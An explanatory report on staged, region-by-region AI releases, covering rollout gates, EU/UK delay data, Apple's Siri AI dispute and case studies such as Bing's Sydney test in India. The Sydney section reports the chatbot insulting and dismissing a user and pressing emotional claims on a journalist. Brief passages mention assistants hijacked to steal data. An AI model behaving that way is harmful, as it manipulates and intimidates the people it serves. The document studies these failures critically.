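# Releasing AI features region by region as a safety practice

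## What does it mean to release an AI feature region by region?

In a staged rollout, a company releases a feature in steps and decides before each one whether to continue. In a regional rollout, it releases the feature in one jurisdiction (a territory with its own laws and regulators, such as a country, the European Union or an American state) and watches what happens there before deciding whether to release it in others. The jurisdiction that gets the feature first is the first region, and the others are the later regions. AI features already reach different countries at different times, often for legal or commercial reasons. Some of these features could do real damage, so staggering their release might also serve as a safety measure if companies chose the order and pace for that purpose.

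A company can stage a release by region, user group, share of users or capability. The first user group might be its own employees, or only vetted people or organisations, which is called trusted access. Staging by share might mean giving the feature to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Staging by capability means releasing a weaker version before the full one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), lists deployment stages that mix several of these methods: internal use, public release, the addition of tools or internet access, and finally open release of the model itself.

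The four kinds are easy to combine. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, a help page for Android app developers, explains how to choose both a percentage of users and a list of countries for the same update.

### A spending assistant, one country at a time

Suppose a company with 10 million subscribers in 40 countries has built an assistant that can buy things with a user's card. If a user asks for a cheap flight, the assistant compares prices, fills in the forms and pays. The company does not know how often the assistant will buy the wrong thing, or how easily a fraudulent shop could trick it into paying.

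Before anyone gets the feature, the company sets entry conditions. The assistant must pass tests against fake shops. The daily spending limit must hold when testers try to break it. The company must have staff who can handle complaints in the local language, and it must have rehearsed switching the feature off.

The company then releases the feature in a country with 200,000 subscribers, but only to a random fifth of them, or 40,000 people. The other 160,000 don't get the feature and serve as the control group. People dispute card payments with or without an AI assistant, so the company can only measure the assistant's effect by comparing the two groups.

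The observation period lasts three months, which is long by software standards, because many people notice a wrong charge only when the statement arrives, and a dispute with a bank can take weeks. During this time the company needs detailed records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, recommends logging at least the version of the model and its tools, each tool call with its arguments and permission checks, and every alert or human takeover. For a spending assistant, this means recording every decision that led to a payment. According to the survey, the logs must also protect privacy, since monitoring could otherwise create a new way for data to leak.

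The gate is the set of conditions, written in advance, that the feature must meet at the end of the three months before it moves to the next region. The company might require that the 40,000 users dispute at most one more payment in 10,000 than the control group does, that it has refunded every loss above $500, and that its engineers can explain every serious incident. The UK government's catalogue offers a useful standard, which is that such conditions should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether the feature has met them. A condition such as "users are broadly satisfied" is too vague to meet that standard.

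Choosing the measures and limits for a gate is hard. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google engineers on testing changes with a small part of live traffic, advises picking the few measures that best reflect problems users would notice, perhaps a dozen at most. The limits must be loose enough to pass good releases but strict enough to stop bad ones. The chapter concerns errors and delays on web servers, where engineers can tune the limits over many releases. A company with a new kind of assistant has no such record, so it will have to set the limits for its first gate partly by guessing.

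If the assistant passes, the company opens it to everyone in the first region and to some users in a second country, where a new observation period begins. The second country has its own entry conditions because its banks, shops and fraudsters are different. If the first region's results are unclear, the company can extend the observation period there instead of expanding.

A bad enough result calls for a rollback, which means withdrawing the feature or restoring its earlier version. The rollback should not have to wait for the gate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes automatic triggers that can start a rollback at any time, such as an alert that data is leaking or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. If the assistant begins sending many small payments to one unknown merchant, the company wants the feature off within minutes. Rollback stops further harm but does not bring back money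 the assistant has already spent, so the company also has to cancel pending orders, revoke the assistant's access to cards and pay refunds.

### Locating users and switching the feature on

Releasing a feature by region assumes that the company knows which country a user is in. It has several clues, each of which indicates something slightly different. The network address, a number attached to the user's internet connection, suggests where the connection comes from, because databases match blocks of addresses to countries. The account country is usually whatever the user entered at sign-up. The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and so usually a country. App stores also keep their own record of a user's country. When a developer limits an Android update to chosen countries, Google delivers it to people whose Google Play accounts are in those countries.

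Take a student from the first region who is spending a year abroad. Her card and her accounts point home, while her network address points to the country where she is studying. The company needs a rule for her. It can demand that all the clues agree, which shuts out travellers and migrants, or accept any one of them, which lets the feature spill into later regions. The sensible choice depends on the risk. With a spending assistant the card's country probably matters most, since that is where the bank will handle a dispute. With a feature that identifies faces in the street, what matters is where the camera is. (People can also disguise their location, which is a separate problem.)

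Switching the feature on is the easy part when it runs on the company's own servers. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* notes that internet companies can launch features from the server side, without installing software on each customer's machine. Typically, the server keeps a list of countries for each feature. When a user opens the assistant, the server looks up the user's country and shows the payment function only if that country is on the list. Geoblocking means refusing a feature to users who appear to be in a given place. The company adds a line to the list to open a new region and deletes the line to roll back.

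Software is harder to withdraw once it is on the user's own device. On Google Play, a developer who halts a staged update stops it from reaching new users, but those who already have it keep it, and the developer cannot remove a country once the staged rollout has begun. If the developer halts an update after releasing it to everyone, Google offers the previous version to new users and to anyone who hasn't yet installed the update, but those who have installed it still keep it. A company that wants to be able to withdraw a risky function from all users should therefore run it on its servers, even if the rest of the assistant is in an app.

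### Two safety purposes, and other reasons for an order

As a safety practice, staging a release is meant to limit harm while the risks are still unknown and to let developers learn about those risks before more people face them. The UK government's catalogue combines both purposes when it advises deploying models in small-scale or reversible ways first, so that developers can notice harm and reduce it before it becomes too large or unavoidable.

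Releasing a feature to a small group first limits how many people a flaw can harm. *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If everyone receives it, 20% of all requests fail, but if it handles only 5% of traffic, the share falls to 1%. The same calculation applies to the assistant. Suppose a hidden flaw costs one user in 1,000 a serious amount of money before the company finds it. A worldwide launch to 10 million subscribers would harm 10,000 people, while the first step in the first region, which reaches 40,000 subscribers, would harm 40.

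That comparison assumes that detection and rollback take about as long in the small release as in the large one, an assumption Google's engineers state for their own case. This is reasonable for a fault that affects a fifth of all requests but doubtful for a rare one, because 40,000 people generate fewer warning signs than 10 million do. A very small first step therefore limits harm the most but provides the least information, so the two purposes conflict.

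Some staggered launches serve neither purpose. A company may open a feature in its home market first because its customers are there, or hold it back elsewhere until its lawyers have finished their work or a government has given permission. From outside, such a launch can look the same as a safety rollout. In a safety rollout, the company waits for evidence from the first region and would stop the expansion if that evidence were bad, whereas a company delayed by legal requirements releases the feature once the legal work or government approval is complete, whatever happened in the first region. The best sign of a safety rollout is a gate, a test for expanding to the next region, that the company writes and publishes in advance, because this commits the company to a test it could fail.

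The motives can also be mixed. A company that launches at home for commercial reasons may still learn a lot if it collects the right data and is willing to act on it.

### From software canaries to GPT-2

The practice comes from ordinary software, where engineers call a release to a small group of users first a canary release. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes choosing that group by random sample, picking the company's own employees, or selecting users with a certain profile. It also mentions starting with one region when users are spread across the world. Region has therefore been one convenient way to divide traffic for some time.

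Engineers, though, were mostly looking for crashes, errors and slow responses. According to the article, they can expect a canary rollout to finish in minutes or hours. Fraud, dependence or manipulation may take months to show, so a company that uses the method to catch such harms has to release much more slowly.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that generates text, in stages because it feared the model would be misused for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company put out four sizes of the model over nine months. The sizes differed in their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and larger versions tended to write more coherent text.

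| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI studied the model and signed agreements with four research groups to study it too. One group, at Cornell University, studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and another, at the Middlebury Institute, looked at use by extremists. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums. They found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in the forums they could see, and they conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped the delay would give the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read.

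The release also had a rudimentary gate. When OpenAI (2019) released the third size, it said that it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the current model could change the plan. The commitment was loose, because OpenAI didn't state what level of misuse would stop the release. By November, other developers had released larger models and students elsewhere had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete test case. By the end, holding back the largest version can't have prevented much harm, so the exercise was useful mainly for what people learned from it.

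Regional staging suits features that a company runs on its own servers, but it fails once the model itself is in circulation. GPT-2 was released in stages of increasing capability, but anyone anywhere could download each version, so the release couldn't be limited to a region or rolled back. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before releasing the weights, the file of parameters needed to run the model. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

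OpenAI had also chosen its own partners, so they may not have been independent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. A company that picks its own first region could likewise pick a lenient one.

Later guidance on AI safety mostly stages releases by user. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes releasing a model first to a small, selected set of businesses that build on it, while the developer can still update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists "staged release to limited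 user groups" among developers' options, alongside access through controlled online services and licences that forbid harmful uses. For models with downloadable weights, it describes release to progressively larger groups, which can expose malfunctions before a model is widely available.

These are descriptions, not recommendations, because the report's remit excludes specific policy advice. One sentence comes close, saying that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". The passages on release do not mention releasing country by country. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues observe that an AI system built in one jurisdiction can cause harm in another, and call for more research into how much the risks differ between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Anyone planning a regional rollout would want that research, because experience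 in the first region is a good guide to later ones only to the extent that their risks are similar.

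## Who decides today which countries get AI features first?

Companies usually make the final decision about where an AI feature launches, within the laws of each market. In 2026, however, the US government began to decide who could use certain models.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The researchers listed 375 releases of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all.

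| Share of releases delayed or withheld | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Meta | about 26% | about 15% |

Around nine releases in ten reached Europe on time. The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases in all. That is close to the sum of 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26), so a model that was late in both markets apparently counts as two cases.

Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model available. The researchers checked which model ranked highest at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The UK never waited for the top model, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even then, European developers could build on the model from the same day as American ones, through the interface that lets other software call it. In principle,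 a European firm could have offered its customers an assistant that ran on Claude 3 Opus while Anthropic's own app was still closed to them.

Delays have also become less common. The researchers found no publicly released model that came late to either market in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that the companies have become more commercial, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators have made clearer how data protection law applies to chatbots.

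### What the researchers could tell about causes

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially where companies trained models on personal data. It seemed to hold back image, audio and live video functions more than text. The UK has broadly the same data protection law as the EU, yet it had fewer delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, when a country gets a feature depends on how its regulators act as well as on its laws.

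The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and regulators could not enforce them before August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in MLex, a regulatory news service, that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute quotes one of the researchers, John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design and apply AI rules.

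The researchers call their attributions tentative because they had to infer each company's motives from public sources, some of which are much better evidence than others. Oona Lagercrantz, writing for CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, recounts that Google postponed its chatbot Bard in Europe after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. The regulator's action is evidence independent of Google's own account. When Meta withheld a Llama model that could handle images and sound, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and outsiders had to rely mostly on Meta's word. Meta may well have been sincere, but a company that is short of computing power or wants weaker rules also has a reason to blame regulators. A company that is worried about harm may also not want to say so about a product it already sells to Americans.

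Meta delayed or withheld releases in the EU more than twice as often as the four companies as a whole, though all four faced the same European rules, which suggests that the law isn't the whole explanation. Meta's training data may account for some of the difference. CEPA reports that in May 2024 Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they objected, and that it paused the plan when the Irish regulator said it broke the law. A company with such a plan faces more legal risk under data protection law than one that trains on other material.

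The dataset also misses features that companies build on top of models, such as AI summaries in a search engine, because it covers only the models themselves. And because it uses the United States as the baseline, it cannot show launches that happened first in another country.

### Apple, Brussels and Siri AI

One of the features missing from the dataset caused the biggest public dispute of 2026 over a regional delay. On 8 June Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and announced that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones and iPads with that year's software. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, Apple had held back AI features there before. Its first set reached European iPhones only in the spring of 2025.

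Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest platforms. The law requires Apple to let other companies' assistants use the same iPhone functions as Siri. Apple says that, under the regulators' reading of the law, any assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act inside any app without the user continuing to see and control what it does. Apple notes that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

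Apple says it designed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which rival assistants could safely use the same functions as Siri AI. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, rejected this plan and every other one it offered.

The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, by contrast, states that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products and that the decision was Apple's alone. Apple must give rivals equivalent access, but only if the user consents. The Commission maintains that Apple never developed a concrete proposal that would comply with the law and instead asked for an exemption of 18 months or more. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier compared the request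 to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit. He objected that no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during the exemption.

In both accounts, Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU about 18 months before its rivals had equal access. Apple presents the gap as time to build protections, while the Commission sees a head start in a young market, and it could easily have been both. The accounts conflict on whether Apple had a workable plan for giving rivals access at the end of that period. Outsiders can't settle that from Apple's announcement, which describes the Trusted System Agent in about a sentence.

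Apple cites safety, but the danger it describes comes from other companies' assistants. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs and on Apple's headset because the gatekeeper rules do not cover those systems. If Apple thought Siri AI itself was too risky for Europeans, it would presumably have kept it off their Macs too. Apple also did not offer to see how the assistant behaved in America before bringing it to Europe. The 18-month plan was a staged rollout of sorts, but it staged access by developer, with Apple first. The plan would have been more convincing as a safety measure if Apple had published the security tests an assistant must pass to get access and had made Siri AI pass them too.

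The underlying worry is still reasonable, and it applies to more than Apple. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must open Android to rival AI services. Under the measures it proposed in April, a competing assistant could send an email through the user's preferred app or order food. An assistant with those powers could do damage if someone hijacked it, whoever made it. The Commission addressed this worry when discussing its earlier decisions on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It said that users' safety is a primary factor and that it consults security experts inside and outside the institution.

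The two sides kept talking. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported on 1 July that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had spoken with Tim Cook that week. But in mid-August, Lefebvre found that Apple still had no clear timetable for launching Siri AI on European iPhones. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reports that people in China will not get it either.

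### Is a product that can't meet the law ready?

Companies usually describe these delays as something regulation imposes on Europeans. Consumer groups answer that a product that doesn't comply with the law is unfinished. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) quotes Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, who argued that people miss nothing when a company cannot guarantee that its AI product is lawful, because such products are "simply not safe to be released" in the EU yet. On this view, the company should make its product comply before launch, and lawmakers should not loosen the rules to suit the product.

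Jackson reports that Meta's AI chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, arrived nine months after their US launch, and in April 2025 they were still available in only eight member states.

Pant's argument works well for data protection. If a company trains a model on people's posts without a valid legal basis, it has already wronged those people, however useful the model is. The pressure has also changed some products. X, for example, agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its Grok model after the Irish regulator took it to court. CEPA adds that Google agreed to greater transparency and stronger user protections for its AI models in Europe.

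The safety argument is weaker for Siri AI, because the DMA is mainly about competition. An assistant that shuts out rivals harms consumers by limiting their choice, but it can still be safe to use. BEUC accuses Apple of using consumer protection as a pretext for keeping people inside its own range of products, rather than relying on the safety argument here. As a precedent it cites live translation on Apple's AirPods, which Apple said it could not bring to the EU because of the DMA and then launched there a few months later. That history is consistent with BEUC's suspicion, but Apple may also have needed those months of engineering to comply, so it doesn't show that the original reason was false.

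According to CEPA, many European policymakers also suspect that companies slow their launches to make a political point against the rules. The companies insist that they are being prudent. Věra Jourová, who led the EU's work on its data protection law, was comfortable with a delay of "one, two months, half a year" if it meant that new technology benefited people. This is a regulator's argument for launching later on safety grounds, but it is not in itself an argument for staging, because Jourová was talking about time to check a product against European law, regardless of what had happened to its users elsewhere.

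### Pilot countries that companies chose themselves

Sometimes a company picks a few countries for no obvious legal reason. On 13 November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan of group chats, in which several people share one conversation with ChatGPT. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI says the purpose is to learn from early users before expanding to more regions and subscription plans, but it doesn't explain why it chose those four places.

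Opening a feature like group chats to whole countries can make practical sense. If OpenAI had given group chats to a random 1% of users worldwide, most of them would have had few friends who could start one. That would explain why the pilot was regional, but not why it began in Japan rather than Canada.

A week later OpenAI announced that early feedback had been positive and that it would open group chats to logged-in users worldwide over the following days. It did not say publicly how it measured success or what result would have stopped the expansion. A week is long enough to find crashes and confusing buttons, but too short to learn whether, for example, teenagers use the feature to bully a classmate.

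OpenAI built safety protections into group chats. If someone under 18 joins a chat, ChatGPT reduces sensitive content for everyone in it, and parents can turn group chats off. ChatGPT also does not use its memory of a user in group chats. But OpenAI announced these protections as finished parts of the product and did not present the pilot as a test of them.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, could do more damage than a group chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025) reported on 21 February that it was available in countries including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. The EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland had to wait until 13 March. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but apply much of its law, so the exclusion seems to follow a legal boundary, though OpenAI said only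 that it was still working on access there.

When Operator arrived in Europe, only adults on a $200-a-month plan could use it. OpenAI said it aimed to bring the agent to cheaper plans after an initial testing period. It therefore tied the testing to subscription price, and the delay in Europe seems to have been unrelated to the testing.

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA (2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Meta might have started in these two countries out of caution, but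 it would also have had good commercial reasons to do so.

### When governments set the order

On 12 June 2026 the US government overrode the companies' own choices with an order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5, which was widely available, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only through trusted access. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the order.

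The order restricted access by nationality rather than location, so it barred a French engineer living in California but not an American in Paris. Anthropic could estimate where its users were but not which passports they held, which is probably why it shut out everybody, including the Americans the order was meant to favour.

The US government also had a say in OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, which reportedly went first to about 20 partners that the government had approved. A list like that affects which countries get access first even if it doesn't mention countries, because a country with no organisation on the list has to wait.

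The GovAI figures include none of this, because the order came after the period the researchers studied and they did not treat trusted access as a delay to a public release. They mention three models that went only to selected organisations in early 2026: Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. They also suggest that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than Europe's own regulation. If so, the argument in Brussels over whether European law drives products away is partly out of date, because changing that law would not get a European bank onto an American list.

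Mythos is the clearest case of a company deliberately restricting a model because of its capabilities. Anthropic withheld it from general release and shared it with organisations that defend computer systems, in a programme called Glasswing. Anthropic selected organisations rather than countries, but countries without a selected organisation still got no early access to a model that could help attackers as well as defenders.

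CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, considered what this means for Europe. In its optimistic reading, other developers may follow Anthropic's example of giving defenders dangerous capabilities before attackers get them. A more neutral reading is that developers will gradually adopt similar release practices to protect their reputations and market access. Europe could then influence those practices through trade and the size of its market. CEPS also cites the consulting firm PwC, which observed that the time between a model's release and its use in attacks shrank dramatically during 2025. Getting access late does a country more harm as that time gets shorter.

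By November 2026 Anthropic had separated access by purpose. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### How much of the order is deliberate safety staging?

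As far as public evidence shows, companies rarely delay AI releases in a region for safety reasons. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases in two markets, which gives 750 occasions on which a company could have held a model back. Of the 68 cases where this happened, 56 were mainly due to regulation, nine were due to other factors, and three had no stated cause. If safety was the real reason for all 12 cases not attributed to regulation, it would explain delays on 1.6% of the 750 occasions. That is a rough upper limit, and the true figure is almost certainly lower because the nine cases include shortages of computing power and missing languages.

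This limit holds only if the researchers read the companies' motives correctly. A company might have had safety worries but cited the law because that was easier to say in public. The researchers also recorded only the main cause of each case, so safety could have been a secondary cause in some of the 56.

A launch delayed for safety reasons is a staged rollout only if the first region's results decide what happens next. The group chat pilot came closest to this, but OpenAI used it to find out whether people liked the feature. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of danger, but it did this by choosing organisations rather than regions.

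Europe may still have benefited from getting AI features later. Americans had been using Meta's chatbots for a year and a half by the time they arrived in Europe, which gave Meta plenty of time to find and fix faults. But Meta was waiting for legal clearance, and in the explanations described here, no company gives American users' experience as a reason for launching in Europe.

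## What have technology companies learned from launching in one place first?

Technology companies have found serious problems by launching in one place first, but have often expanded before fixing them. Five cases are well documented publicly: a Microsoft chatbot, a redesign of Facebook's main feed, Google's AI search summaries, Waymo's driverless taxis and a WhatsApp limit on forwarding messages. The cases differ most in how the company responded to what it learned.

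### Sydney in India

In late 2020 Microsoft began testing a chat feature for its Bing search engine in India, under the code name Sydney. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When she threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen. Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what other users saw later.

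Willison (2023) notes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that Gupta posted a week before ChatGPT launched. Microsoft therefore had a public description of the problem more than two months before it opened the new Bing to more people in February 2023.

That preview went to testers in more than 169 countries, and the same behaviour appeared within days. In a long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. Microsoft concluded that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. It capped conversations at five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft could have applied this simple cap before the launch if the Indian complaint had reached the right people.

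Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

The forum thread shows one place where Microsoft lost feedback from the test. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know that the chatbot existed, and asked whether the post was about a Bing issue. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A representative who has never heard of a test can't recognise a complaint about it as a test result, and probably has no way to send it to the engineers. Parakhin's team evidently drew its conclusion from data that didn't include the thread.

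Average ratings would not have helped much either. After a week of the global preview, Microsoft announced that users had approved of 77% of the answers, Bloomberg reported. A chatbot can get that score even if it threatens a few people who talk to it for an hour, so someone has to read individual complaints to find faults that are rare but alarming.

Parts of Microsoft may have known more than Parakhin did. Bloomberg also reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November. If so, the engineers had some of the information, but it did not delay the launch.

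Long conversations triggered the fault everywhere, so it had nothing to do with India, and in that respect the first region was a very good predictor of the later ones. Location probably affected how much attention the fault received. Gupta's complaint sat on a support forum for three months, whereas Roose's conversation was on the front page of his newspaper within days. A company that tests far from its headquarters and the journalists who cover it needs a better system for collecting complaints, because it can't rely on news coverage to alert it to faults.

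Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a good argument for testing in the real world, but Microsoft had already done so and had not used the information a member of the public volunteered.

### The missing approval for GPT-4

Microsoft also ran at least part of the Indian test without the safety approval it was supposed to get. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, and a model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release. A test on members of the public in India seems to be the kind of release the board was meant to review.

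Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 *New York Times* story, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

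Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this in the same story. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

Microsoft had reversed that denial by June 2024, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the reversal in *OpenAI #8*, shortly after Kokotajlo spoke out. Mowshowitz relays the newspaper's report that Microsoft had confirmed testing an early version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and quotes Roose's remark that such a public reversal is very rare. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* mistakenly places the confirmation after an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026.

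OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's board about the test, according to an extract from a later book by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. *The New Yorker*, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, reported that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter was more or less ignored.

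Microsoft confirmed that the approval was missing. Kokotajlo claims that the safety board knew about the strange behaviour and let the launch go ahead. He was partly repeating what others had told him, although Hilton's recollection fits his account. If Kokotajlo is right, the Indian results did reach people whose job was to act on them, and the failure went well beyond a confused support agent. It is also unclear which model Gupta was talking to, because Microsoft said only that Sydney used "earlier models".

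In either case, Microsoft never published a condition that the Indian test had to meet before a wider release, so nobody had to look for complaints and decide whether they were serious enough to justify a delay.

### Facebook's Explore Feed in six countries

Facebook stopped a rollout after a regional test, though the harm the test caused was not the main reason the company gave. Facebook's main feed had mixed posts from users' friends with posts from Pages, the accounts that newspapers, businesses and charities run. In October 2017, Facebook moved posts from Pages to a separate feed called Explore for users in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. A Page could still appear in the main feed if it paid for advertising.

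Few people opened the second feed, and publishers felt the effect almost at once. Filip Struhárik, a journalist at the Slovak newspaper *Denník N*, found that likes, comments and shares on Slovakia's 60 largest media Pages had fallen to about a quarter of their previous level. Stevan Dojčinović, who edited the Serbian investigative site KRIK, protested in *The New York Times* that outlets like his relied on Facebook to reach readers because the government dominated the mainstream media. He described a harm that Facebook's designers in California do not seem to have considered. Whether a company may fairly run such a test on young democracies is a separate question.

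This harm was visible because Facebook ran the test on whole countries. If it had instead moved Page posts for a random 1% of its users worldwide, a Slovak newspaper would have lost at most about 1% of its Facebook audience, a drop it could not have distinguished from an ordinary bad week. Facebook could still have measured how those users felt about the new feed, but it would have learned almost nothing about whether newspapers could survive it. When a feature affects institutions that depend on a whole population, a regional test can reveal effects that a random sample of users cannot.

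Even so, Facebook had to learn about the damage from outsiders. It had designed the test to find out whether people preferred a separate feed for friends and family. Facebook ended the test in March 2018. Adam Mosseri, then the head of the News Feed, said people surveyed were less satisfied with the posts they saw and did not feel more connected to their friends. He also acknowledged that the change had made important information harder to find and that Facebook had not communicated the test clearly.

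The test therefore prevented a worldwide launch of the two-feed design, but it had less effect on the policy behind that design. In January 2018, while the test was still running, Facebook announced that it would show everyone more posts from friends and family and fewer from Pages, and warned publishers that they might reach fewer people. This was milder than removing publishers' posts from the main feed. But publishers everywhere faced some of the same loss before Facebook had published anything about what had happened to publishers in the six countries.

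### Google's AI Overviews in the United States

On 14 May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews above ordinary search results for users across the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One was advice to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, which came from an old joke on Reddit. Another was advice to eat at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

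Google had tested the feature for a year before this. From May 2023, people in the United States could sign up for an experimental version, and by the end of that year Google had offered it in more than 120 countries. But these users had volunteered to try an experiment. In May 2024 the summaries appeared by default to people who had not asked for them, and some of those people began typing strange questions to see what would happen. This change in who used the feature and how they used it seems to have mattered far more than which country they were in.

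Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said on 30 May that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. There was little serious writing on the subject, so the system had summarised a joke. She argued that some errors appear only when millions of people use a feature, and announced more than a dozen changes. Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and users' posts, and tightened the rules for showing summaries on health topics.

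Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May and changed it within about two weeks based on the results there. In August it extended the improved version to Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, and in October to more than 100 countries.

Google's timetable barely changed, though. At the American launch, it predicted that the feature would reach more than a billion people by the end of the year, and in October it announced that the feature had passed a billion monthly users. Google did not publish an error rate that the summaries had to meet before release in more countries, so it is hard to tell whether it expanded because it had evidence that the fixes worked or would have done so anyway.

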